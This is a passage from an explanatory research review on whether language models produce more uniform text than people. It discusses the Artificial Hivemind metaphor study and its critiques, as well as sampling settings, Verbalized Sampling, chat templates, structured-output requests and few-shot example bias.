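The baseline was random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Nearly all such pairs answer different requests, so they would have little in common no matter who wrote them.

In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They plotted the 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional map and described just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warned that such similarity could make human thinking more uniform, and concluded that developers need to address it in training.

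*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. Its two-dimensional maps captured only 25–41% of the variation in the embeddings. Clustering methods that used more of that variation found 4 to 52 clusters per topic, depending on the method.

The number of clusters doesn't show how many ideas there are, so Schaeffer and colleagues also had the model Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. It labeled their own 750 answers and 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them.

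| Time compared to | New answers | Original authors' answers |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because some answers contain several metaphors and the table omits some metaphors, such as a sculptor (18.4% of the new answers). The labels contradict the description of two main clusters, but they show even stronger concentration on one metaphor. Among the new answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, whereas two equally common metaphors would give 2. Jiang and colleagues had acknowledged that their split into river and weaver might be too simple and that embeddings might miss some creative variation.

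Time was also a favourable example for their claim because, of the 12 topics in the new test, it had the most similar answers within each model.

#### What is the right baseline?

Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the random pairs with a stricter baseline of pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs share a topic, a language and often a format, and their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, so a score above 0.8 doesn't show that two answers express the same idea.

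Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues reported that even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The stricter baseline could still be wrong in either direction. All its answers come from models rather than people, so any style that models share makes even answers with different ideas more alike, which would make the remaining effect look too small. But people also have the same idea sometimes, and the baseline excludes every pair of answers that share an idea, which would make the effect look too large. The river, for example, is among the oldest metaphors for time, so many people might choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from chatbots.

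*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* provides human answers and uses the same embedding model. Its requests and models differ, so the figures below are only roughly comparable. The figures from Schaeffer and colleagues are medians, and the others are means.

| Pair of answers | Similarity | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Models, different requests | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same request | 0.66 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
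| Models, same request, different ideas | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two models, same request | 0.75 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |
| One model, same request | 0.86 | *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* |

One model's answers to the same request score about 0.75 higher in similarity than answers to different requests, but only 0.20 higher than two people's answers to the same request. Most of the gap in the original comparison therefore seems to come from the answers sharing a request, as Schaeffer and colleagues argue. But the human answers also support the central finding of Jiang and colleagues, because models repeat themselves more than people repeat each other, and different models are also more alike than different people, though by a smaller margin.

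Another of the original results still has no human baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight different models on average. All 50 would come from one model if each model's answers were completely distinct from the others', and they would come from about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. Eight is between those two numbers, but the same test on 25 human writers could also give a result between them.

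Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the fix has to come from training, because rewording the prompt made the answers more diverse in their tests. Neither study measured whether similar answers make people's thinking more uniform.

### Are varied contexts a fair match for varied authors?

Ghods, Liu and colleagues argue in *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing* that the gap arises because human authors bring different experiences to a request, while a model starts from the same prompt every time. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on two tasks. In the first, the models responded to 100 story prompts from r/WritingPrompts, each of which had up to ten human stories. In the second, the models read the first half of 100 human stories from another Reddit forum and continued them.

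| Variance in style | People | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Story prompt only | 2.11 | 0.34–0.50 |
| First half of a human story | 1.49 | 1.67–2.40 |

Given only a prompt, the models wrote stories that varied much less in style than the human stories and were more alike in meaning. Given half a story, they varied more in style than the human writers, and their range of similarity in meaning overlapped completely with the human range. Giving them 30% or 70% of the story instead made little difference to the results for meaning. Ghods and colleagues describe this as "a small amount of context", but they kept only stories of 500 to 2,000 words, so even 30% is 150 to 600 words.

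The style result suggests that models can imitate varied authors when they have a long sample of each one's writing. The result for meaning is harder to interpret because the first test compares several stories written from the same prompt, while the second compares continuations of 100 different stories. Those continuations would differ in characters and setting even if the model always chose the most predictable ending. Separating the effect of context from the effect of different stories would require several people and a model to each continue the same opening several times.

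A difference in tone also remained in both tests. About 30% of the human stories were negative overall, and the models' stories were more often positive, even when they continued a human opening. According to a note on the paper, the work was a class project, and its results reveal more about flaws in similarity measures than about whether models make writing uniform.

Assigning the model different personalities is a better test than giving it half of a human author's story, because it varies the supposed author without supplying any of the story. Half a story contains choices about plot, character and style that the human author had to make unaided, so it is not a fair substitute for a different author.

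Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, did this for short stories, smartphone slogans and unusual uses of everyday objects. They combined high and low levels of five personality traits into 32 personas and measured variety with this ratio:

diversity ratio = (1 − average similarity of model texts) / (1 − average similarity of human texts)

A ratio below 1 means narrowing. Adding personas raised the ratio from 0.18 to 0.93 for GPT-5.4's slogans and from 0.67 to 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The ratio rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, but it barely changed for GPT-5.4's ideas for unusual uses. The lack of different starting points can therefore explain much of the gap on some tasks but not on others.

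Whether personas make a comparison fairer depends on the comparison's purpose. A researcher who wants a model to simulate a population can reasonably give it a different persona each time. But most people who ask a chatbot for a slogan don't specify a personality. To find out how varied their slogans will be, researchers should give the model the same plain request that the human participants got.

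### Designing a sound comparison

A comparison that avoids these problems would include the following steps:

1. **Collect several human texts for each request.** They should come from different people, with good evidence that no one used a chatbot. Two per request are the minimum, but 20 or more give a much clearer picture of the rare answers.
2. **Give the models the same requests.** This includes any length limit, time period or intended reader. If people ignore the length limit, the researcher should report both sets' actual lengths and repeat the analysis on texts of similar length.
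3. **Treat both sets alike.** The same rules for removing faulty texts should apply to each, and the researcher should report how many texts they remove.
4. **Compare texts within each request.** The researcher can then average over requests, and should report each model separately before comparing different models with one another.
5. **Use a baseline of people against people.** The ratio then shows how much the model varies relative to human variation on the same task. Comparing one random half of the human texts with the other half shows how far the ratio can move from 1 by chance.

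Azad and Baten meet most of these conditions. Each of their three story prompts asked for about 100 words and had 20 to 35 human stories. They sampled equal numbers of human and model texts and, in the tasks where people gave several answers, used only one per person in each sample. Without personas, the ratios and their entire 95% intervals were below 1 for all three models on all three tasks. Mismatched tasks or different numbers of texts therefore don't fully explain the narrowing.

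The size of the gap depends on the measure. For the stories, the ratios were between 0.37 and 0.49 when Azad and Baten compared the full texts, and between 0.51 and 0.59 when they compared plot summaries. For unusual uses of objects, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.31 with embeddings and 0.72 when the measure was whether two answers proposed the same use. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 0.94 on the same-use measure.

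## Do sampling settings cause the narrowing?

The simplest explanation for the narrowing is that a model's probabilities cover the full range of human writing, but sampling settings that favor likely words hide it. If that were right, users could restore the missing variety by changing a setting, without retraining the model.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Before the software draws a token, it converts the model's raw scores for all the tokens into probabilities. With *zᵢ* for the score of token *i* and *T* for the temperature:

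pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature of 1, the model samples tokens from its own probabilities. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens more likely, and raising it brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so its answers to the same prompt don't vary.

Suppose the first token of an answer can be a heading marker, an ordinary word, or a token that makes no sense there:

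| Temperature | Heading marker | Ordinary word | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 22.2% | 7.4% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes the ordinary word about 2.5 times as likely, but the nonsense more than seven times as likely. The chance of an error also grows with the length of the text. If every token carried the same risk, a ten-token sentence would contain at least one error 54% of the time at a temperature of 2, compared with 10% at 1.

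Other settings remove unlikely tokens before the model samples one. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their probabilities total at least *p*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

At a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 or a min-p of 0.05 would remove only the nonsense. A top-p of 0.9 would also remove the ordinary word, so every answer would open with a heading. Strict settings can therefore cause narrowing. In this example, raising the temperature to 2 while keeping top-p at 0.9 would widen the output without letting in nonsense, with 76% of answers opening with a heading and 24% with the ordinary word.

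But narrowing also occurs without a low temperature. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared people's word associations with those of three models, and counted the different first responses to each word:

| Source | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 14.5 | 33.8 |
| Llama | 6.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| People | 38.4 | |

At a temperature of 1, all three models varied much less than people. Raising the temperature to 2 brought Mistral's variation close to the human level but barely changed Qwen's, because Qwen's top response scored far above the alternatives. The test also favoured high temperatures, because errors can't accumulate in one-word answers.

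Training appears to narrow output more than the usual sampling settings do. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* lowered a base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and raised its top-p from 0.7 to 0.95. The variety of its answers, measured with embeddings, fell by 11% on average. It fell by 62% between the base model and a version fine-tuned on reasoning examples. The 11% probably understates the effect of temperature, because the higher top-p would have offset part of it.

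### Why more randomness brings more errors

The safe combination in the invented example works only because the nonsense ranks last. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, tested 14 models and found two faults in their probabilities that make this rare:

- **Order:** Some unacceptable tokens rank above acceptable ones, so no cutoff can separate the two groups.
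- **Shape:** A few acceptable tokens get most of the probability. The other acceptable ones are in a long tail with many errors, which are individually unlikely but have a large combined probability once the temperature rises.

To test the order, the researchers stopped a model partway through an answer and made it continue with each of many candidate tokens. The model completed each version by picking the most likely token at each step, and a judge model scored the result out of 10.

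For a story that began with "In", the top-ranked next token was "2045", which gave a score of 10. The token ranked 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded" and a score of 7, below the threshold of 9 for an acceptable text. The token ranked 507th produced "Inebriated" and a score of 10. The token ranked 35,007th also gave a score of 10, with a story involving Darth Vader's castle. Because "Ineeded" came from a higher-ranked token, any cutoff that allows "Inebriated" also allows it.

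Keeping good tokens while excluding bad ones became harder over three successive tokens, and larger models did only slightly better. Some of the measured difficulty may come from errors by the judge, which agreed with human ratings on about 81% of 100 texts.

For the shape, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used tasks with a known set of right answers, such as naming a random US state. This let them calculate two exact quantities at every temperature:

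validity = total probability of all acceptable answers

diversity = exp(H) / number of acceptable answers

Here exp(H) is the effective number of acceptable answers, so diversity is 1 when they are all equally likely. Higher temperatures made the states' probabilities more equal, but invalid answers took up much of the probability before the states were close to equally likely.

The researchers then set the cutoff to keep as many tokens as were acceptable at each step, without specifying which ones. With this cutoff and a suitable temperature, Llama-3.1-8B reached full validity and full diversity on the states task. The model had ranked the acceptable tokens first, and ordinary cutoffs had failed only because they kept the wrong number of tokens. Even this cutoff fell short when the model had to write random numbers with a limit on their sum, so its ranking was also wrong on that task.

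A higher temperature is therefore useful when acceptable alternatives rank above the errors and a cutoff can remove the errors. It mostly adds mistakes when the alternatives are mixed in with errors or are far less likely than the most likely option.

The paper also proves that these losses multiply over a text. Suppose a token's probability falls by a constant factor with each step down the ranking, and the acceptable tokens rank highest. As validity approaches 100%, the limit on diversity approaches 2⁻ᵐ, where *m* is the number of positions with at least two acceptable tokens. With ten such positions, that is about 0.1%. This result depends on the assumed probability distribution. A model that gave all acceptable tokens equal probability and the others almost none would avoid the loss.

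A diversity score of 1 also requires more variety than people show. People asked to name a state wouldn't choose all 50 equally often, so a model could score well below 1 and still vary as much as they do.

### Choices made early in a text

Temperature acts on each token separately, but a text's layout can depend on a few tokens near the beginning. Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, and one is a heading marker with a 99% chance at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, the heading marker still has a 91% chance. The higher temperature also makes hundreds of later word choices more varied, so the answers differ in wording but mostly keep the same layout.

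An early sentence can also set the number of paragraphs. An answer that opens with "there are three reasons" will probably have three paragraphs of reasons, and sampling more randomly after that sentence may only produce an answer with the wrong number of reasons.

One experiment by Banayeeanzade and colleagues shows how much the opening matters. They restricted the first two tokens to acceptable ones, then let the model continue normally. For the standard methods, they chose the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of answers acceptable.

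| Method | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|
| Acceptable tokens only, first two positions | 0.40 |
| Top-k | 0.33 |
| Min-p | 0.29 |
| Top-p | 0.25 |
| Temperature without a cutoff | 0.25 |

Changing two tokens made the complete answers more varied than any standard setting did. The differences are rough, because each average has a standard deviation of 0.11 to 0.15. The first token was also drawn with equal probability from 1,000 acceptable tokens, so the gain reflects a more even choice of openings as well as the removal of errors.

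### Effects on length and layout

Few experiments measure how sampling settings affect length, and those that do mostly report averages, which don't show whether the spread of lengths changed. In *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2026), a model's answers averaged between 150.9 and 152.1 tokens at every temperature tested. When the model received retrieved documents, the average rose from 259.5 tokens at a temperature of 0.1 to 268.9 at 0.9.

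*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) has the same limitation. It compared temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 in the same 199 situations and found no statistically detectable effect on five measures of style and content.

High temperatures can change the layout of a model's text without bringing it closer to the variety in human writing. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions on a numerical scale. Higher temperatures barely changed the ratings, but the answers departed from the requested template more often and included irrelevant text. At a temperature of 2, most of the models were incoherent. *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) likewise warns that with more randomness, output departs from the required format more often and takes more work to clean up. A simple count of layouts would record these failures as extra variety.

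### Asking for one answer at a time

Asking for one answer at a time could also hide a model's range. Repeated requests for a joke about coffee, for example, often produce similar jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead asks the model for several answers at once, typically five, and for the probability of each. The prompt can also ask for only unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10.

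They reason that the most typical single joke is a stereotyped one, but the most typical list of jokes with probabilities should resemble the range that the base model learned. They attribute the concentration on stereotyped answers to human raters' preference for familiar text, which preference training may pass on to the model.

In one example, the model had to write a story beginning "Without a goodbye". With the ordinary prompt, all three sample stories opened with a woman called Elara vanishing and her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, the three stories were about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

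Across poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling raised embedding diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. Zhang and colleagues also followed one family of models through training. With ordinary prompting, the diversity score on poems fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30%, about two thirds of the base model's level. Combining the method with a higher temperature, top-p or min-p further improved the balance between variety and quality.

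A list might be enough without the probabilities. The researchers asked people to rate how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list produced over 90% of the gain. For poems and stories, most of the gain came only with the probabilities.

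Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found little benefit from the probabilities. Their main aim was to train a router, a program that picks the best model for each question, but they also compared prompts. Their score adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides it by the highest possible total. These are the results for 50 answers to open-ended questions:

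| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List all the answers you can think of | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling format, no probabilities | 8.9% | 7.3% |
| Verbalized Sampling format, with probabilities | 9.1% | 7.3% |

This version asked for all possible answers instead of five, so it didn't exactly repeat the original method. Its questions also often had short answers, such as a title or a joke. The result therefore fits the human ratings for jokes and doesn't contradict those for poems and stories.

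When Liu and colleagues chose a model at random for each question, asking for a list of answers instead of one at a time raised the number of distinct answers out of 50 from 13.7 to 27.8, but lowered average quality from 4.9 to 3.7 out of 10. On another set of questions, answers in lists were about 65% shorter. Later answers in a list also tended to be worse.

Lists also complicate the comparison with people. A model's earlier answers in a list are part of its context, so it can avoid repeating them. People who answer separately don't see each other's answers, so five of them might all name California, whereas a list of five states normally has no repeats. A fairer test would generate many lists and take one answer at random from each.

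Rewording a request can increase variety without a list. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their metaphor prompt, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that wording, the number of independent directions in which answers varied, as measured with embeddings, rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant.

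In the original Hivemind study, most answers remained very similar with min-p sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this weak evidence about other sampling methods, because the human ratings that min-p's developers collected show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

A new prompt can recover variety that sampling settings can't because it changes the model's probabilities, while temperature and cutoffs only rescale or trim the existing ones. The recovered answers show that the trained model can still produce much of the missing variety, but is very unlikely to do so in response to an ordinary request. Training may have removed the rest, or other prompts might recover it.

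This evidence is mainly about content and wording. The new metaphor prompts changed the median length to between 0.74 and 3.01 times the original, but this doesn't show that any one prompt produced a wider range of lengths. Zhang and colleagues did compare models with people in simulated conversations about donating to charity. Verbalized Sampling brought the donation amounts and the variety of wording closer to the human ones, but the models' messages remained harder to read than people's.

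## Does the format of the prompt cause it?

Rewording a request can make a model's answers more varied, but a chatbot also receives the chat template that the software puts around the request, a fixed set of markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Llama 3's template puts a start-of-text marker and a header with the word "user" before the request, and an end-of-message marker and a header with the word "assistant" after it. The model's answer begins after the second header. Without the template, the model receives only the request and continues it like any other text.

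The same words can lead to very different text with and without the template. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave models openings with no topic, such as "Let's think step by step." With the template, the models often briefly asked what the user wanted to think through. Without it, they wrote fiction, program code, exam questions and religious texts.

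### Answers with and without the template

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested whether the template makes answers more alike. They gave five small post-trained models nine tasks:

- **Short answers:** writing a sentence from a few given words (CommonGen), and answering questions from ELI5 and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries
- **Stories:** continuing openings from three collections (WritingPrompts, ROCStory and Story Cloze)
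- **Open requests:** writing a news item on any topic, recommending a travel destination, and recommending a book

For the first six tasks, they drew ten answers to each of 512 prompts and measured the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. For the open requests, they drew 1,024 answers, had GPT-4o label the topic, place or title in each, and calculated the entropy of the labels. These are some of the scores, with the template first and without it second:

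| Model | CommonGen | ROCStory | News | Travel | Books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.27 | 0.19 → 0.38 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 1.31 → 2.50 | 1.49 → 4.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.17 → 0.22 | 3.87 → 3.73 | 4.45 → 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.37 | 0.12 → 0.11 | 1.02 → 3.37 | 4.30 → 4.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.29 → 0.30 | 0.21 → 0.47 | 0.10 → 0.15 | 2.51 → 2.89 | 2.29 → 3.15 |
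| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.26 → 0.29 | 0.26 → 0.37 | 0.07 → 0.15 | 1.65 → 3.23 | 2.61 → 4.34 |

Across all nine tasks, answers varied more without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. In the four exceptions, all included in the table (Llama on CommonGen, Tulu on travel, and Qwen on news and books), removing the template lowered variety by only 4–9%. The effect on CommonGen was small for most models, probably because the given words already determine much of the sentence.

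The paper defines its entropy score as a share of the maximum, so the score can't exceed 1. The travel and book scores are above 1, so they must be ordinary entropies. If they use natural logarithms, Llama's effective number of books rose from about 4 to about 56.

Yun and colleagues also compared the spread of lengths, but only for the news task. Without the template, the standard deviations of token count and sentence count were larger for all five models. The paper shows this in a chart but doesn't give the values. The standard deviations could also be larger because the answers were longer on average, with the same relative spread.

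Faulty answers could also account for some of the extra spread. In the topic-free test by Kwon and Zou, which used no template, 1.9% of DeepSeek's outputs and 10.3% of Qwen's got stuck repeating a phrase. Over 96% of these loops continued until the token limit. Even one such loop can greatly raise the standard deviation, as with the *CASTILLO* answer that got stuck on "Wally".

However, loops probably don't explain most of the news result. They would have lowered the share of distinct word sequences, but that share was higher in all five models' news items without the template. Text that drifts from the request could still have raised it.

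### How a template could narrow the answers

To find out which part of the template matters, Yun and colleagues compared four forms of the same request on three models and three tasks:

| Form | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Full template | The request between the markers used in training |
| Fake template | The same layout with invented markers |
| Minimal dialogue | The request between plain-text labels such as "user" and "assistant" |
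| Bare instruction | The request alone |

The bare instruction gave the most varied answers. Minimal dialogue gave more variety than either template but clearly less than the bare instruction. Replacing the real markers with invented ones increased variety only a little.

The explanation that Yun and colleagues propose has several steps:

1. During fine-tuning, every example answer follows the same markers, so the model learns to associate them with assistant-style answers.
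2. When someone uses the model, the same markers make the usual openings of such answers much more likely.
3. The model samples one of these few openings and the rest of the answer follows from it, so the answers also tend to have similar content and layout.

The researchers measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities over the first 50 tokens of its answers to 128 instructions. Entropy was lower with the template, especially early in the answer.

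Lower entropy fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. After a bare instruction, the model may split its probability among answering, adding another instruction and continuing with something else, which also raises entropy. Part of the difference in entropy may therefore come from this split rather than from a wider range of answers.

The invented markers also complicate the first step, because the model's answers were still less varied even though it had never seen these markers in training. Anything that looks like a conversation may be enough to reduce variety, but the fake templates kept familiar words such as "user" and "assistant" or "bot". Qwen's results also combine two changes, because removing its template removed a system message that introduces the model as a helpful assistant.

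Raising the temperature made answers more varied in both formats, but by much less with the template, so the narrowing persisted. The gap between formats also appeared in every size of Qwen3 model the researchers tested, with written reasoning turned off.

### Training and using a model in the same format

If the template works only because the model saw it in training, training without a template should remove its effect. In a second experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small base model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the same data in different formats. They tested how varied each version's output was, and how well it solved maths problems and followed instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of words.

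| Format in training | Format in use | ROCStory variety | Natural Questions variety | Books variety | Maths | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | | | 26% | 18% |
| Template | Template | 0.36 | 0.50 | 4.41 | 39% | 31% |
| Template | Bare | 0.47 | 0.67 | 3.66 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare | Bare | 0.40 | 0.72 | 3.93 | 44% | 31% |
| Template, plus one third plain text | Template | 0.38 | 0.51 | 3.86 | 40% | 32% |

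Performance on maths and instructions depended on using the same prompt format as in training. The model trained on bare instructions did at least as well as the one trained and used with the template, while the model trained with the template did much worse when prompted without it.

On five of the paper's six tests of ability, the model's score without its template was closer to the base model's than to its own score with the template. Removing the template therefore seems to undo much of what fine-tuning taught the model, including how to follow instructions. Some of the added variety probably came from answers that didn't do what the prompt asked.

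The model trained on bare instructions is a better test because it followed instructions well. If the narrowing were only a learned response to a familiar format, bare instructions should have come to trigger it too. This partly happened with short stories, where the model gained only 31% as much variety on ROCStory, and 18% as much on Story Cloze, as the template-trained model gained from dropping its template. But on WritingPrompts it gained 80% as much, and on both sets of questions it gained more. The markers may therefore have an effect of their own on some tasks, though the evidence comes from one small model.

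Its answers were also good. Each model wrote up to 32 answers to each of 805 general requests, and a reward model, which predicts human preferences, picked the best. The model trained on bare instructions did better than the one trained and used with the template, while dropping the template after training made results worse. Because only the best answer counted, this test doesn't show how many of the others were off-task.

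Mixing plain text into the training data barely raised variety, as the last row shows. Switching at random among several chat templates didn't help on most tasks either, which fits the idea that any conversation-like layout has a similar effect. For book recommendations, however, the model trained and used with the template had the highest variety of all.

### Comparisons with human stories

Yun and colleagues had no human reference set, so they couldn't tell whether more variety meant variety closer to that of people. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) used 53 prompts from r/WritingPrompts with 50 human stories each, all written before chatbots were common. It compared the base and post-trained versions of five small models. Every prompt included the first 20 tokens of a human story so that even a base model would normally continue with a story.

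The post-trained models wrote less varied stories than their base versions even without a chat template. With the template, variety fell further on every measure except Llama 3.1 8B's variety of wording, which did not fall significantly. Recall, the share of human stories within the model's range, was also lower after post-training.

This is better evidence than the bare-prompt comparison because the openings ruled out much of the off-task text. It still isn't a perfect test of the template, because the chat version changed the wording as well as the markers, replacing "The story is as follows" with "Write a story". The 50 different human openings also added variety to every set, which may have hidden some of the narrowing.

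More recently, Kwon and Zou repeated the Hivemind experiment, asking fourteen models for a metaphor about time 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. The evidence is a two-dimensional map with examples, the same kind of plot that made the original answers look like only two clusters. It supports the idea that the template makes answers less varied, but doesn't show by how much.

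### Is the template a cause or a switch?

Removing the template from a post-trained model's prompt changes its output, so in that sense the template is a cause. But the evidence below suggests that the template mainly triggers habits the model learned in training.

First, when each model used its own template, models with different training differed greatly in how varied their answers were. On four of the six tasks scored with embeddings, Tulu's answers with its template were more varied than those of any of the other four models without theirs. If the template were the main cause of uniformity, removing it should have mattered more than the choice of model.

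Second, an assistant-like opening can narrow the output of a model that has had no assistant training. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". The completions varied, and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of completions, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

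The effect was weaker for other topics. For example, the most common metaphor for nostalgia made up only 16–31% of each model's completions. Averaged over five topics, though, the assistant-like opening gave the most uniform answers in all three models. The base models must have learned these preferences from their original training text. That text may include chatbot answers copied from the web, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged more readily because its training text contained more of them.

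A template that acts as a switch can still matter a great deal, because commercial chatbots add it to every request and their users can't remove it. Developers who run an open model can remove it, but the answers get worse.

None of these studies separates the effect of training on length from the effect of the template. To do so, a study would need to test a base model and its post-trained version, each with and without the template, on requests that several people had also answered.

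### Requests for a format

The wording of a request can also narrow the range of answers. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) gave 44 models 31 prompts, such as "Name a tree" or "Pick a word," that have many acceptable one-word answers. Some versions asked for the answer in a format that programs use to exchange data, such as JSON or XML. Parikh measured how unexpected each model's answers were, given the other models' answers. A negative change in this measure means that the models agreed more.

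| Requested format | Change in unexpectedness, in bits | Share of "serendipity" for "Pick a word" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 (not significant) | 52% |
| Square brackets | +0.13 | 41% |

Parikh attributes most of the effect to training models to use other software, which often requires replies in JSON or XML. A general effect of structured text would not explain why square brackets made answers more varied. But all four data formats made the answers to "Pick a word" less varied, so the original training text probably contributes too.

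The result is mostly about different models becoming more alike. Within a single model, the number of different answers per sample fell only slightly, from 0.42 without a format to 0.39 with JSON. A model's most common answer can also change completely. When asked for a colour, Claude Fable 5 never gave "cerulean" in the ordinary version and always gave it in JSON. Researchers who collect answers in JSON because it is easier to process may therefore measure a different range of answers from the one chatbot users see.

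Asking a model to be creative does not reliably increase variety. When Yun and colleagues gave a small Llama model this instruction with the template in place, its variety on ROCStory rose only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for a bare prompt. The instruction worked better than removing the template for travel recommendations, but for books it reduced entropy from 2.15 to 0.95.

### System prompts and length instructions

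A system prompt can impose one format on all of a chatbot's answers because it comes before every request. If it asks for short paragraphs and headings, even answers to unrelated questions may share that layout. Milička and colleagues tested a leaked ChatGPT prompt and showed that such text can shift style strongly. Researchers who use a model through a programming interface usually don't include the chatbot's system prompt, so their results may not match what chatbot users see. Kwon and Zou tested only open models, partly to avoid such hidden instructions.

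Prompt wording that doesn't mention length seems to have little effect on how much a model writes. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* compares ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but had little effect on output quantity. The paper notes that this small effect is to be expected, since the prompts didn't address quantity.

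An explicit length instruction can narrow the range of lengths, as the limit of 5 to 10 words did for the rewritten search queries. But the variation also depends on the material in the prompt. Akpinar and colleagues' rewritten abstracts varied much less in length than those written from the full papers, even though the word guideline was the same.

Length instructions that differ between requests can also widen the range. Suppose a researcher asks for 20, 60, 150, 270 and 500 words, the lengths in the human reference set from the first table. A model that follows these instructions exactly will match the human spread, with an SD ratio of 1. This can make synthetic data more realistic, but the variety comes from the researcher's choice of lengths, so it doesn't show how much the model would vary in response to ordinary requests.

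## Do examples in the prompt narrow the output or widen it?

A researcher can put example texts in the prompt instead of specifying a length or layout for each text. Examples could widen the output by showing the model how much real texts differ. A prompt with a one-line email, a long complaint and a message without punctuation is evidence that all three are acceptable. But examples could also narrow the output, because the model may copy them. If every prompt contains the same three emails, hundreds of outputs might be variations on those three.

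### How examples bias a model

Most evidence of copying comes from classification, where a model sees labelled examples and then labels a new text. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reported that GPT-3 favoured the most common label among the examples (majority-label bias) and labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). In one test, three quarters of the examples were positive but the last one was negative, and GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new texts negative. GPT-3 was sometimes less accurate with one example than with none, because it often repeated that example's label. The paper reports both biases in text generation too.

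A third problem is copy bias, where a model reuses words from the examples instead of working out the task they illustrate. Newer models still differ in how much they copy. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested 17 models on problems where copying a nearby example gave one answer and combining information from the whole prompt gave another. About a third of the models favored the copied answer, a few favored neither, and the rest favored the one that combined information.

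Models also respond to the length of examples. In Schoch and Ji's classification tests, when the examples in one category were longer than those in another, the difference generally began to affect the models' answers at about eight examples. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens was enough. But these tests didn't cover the length of generated text.

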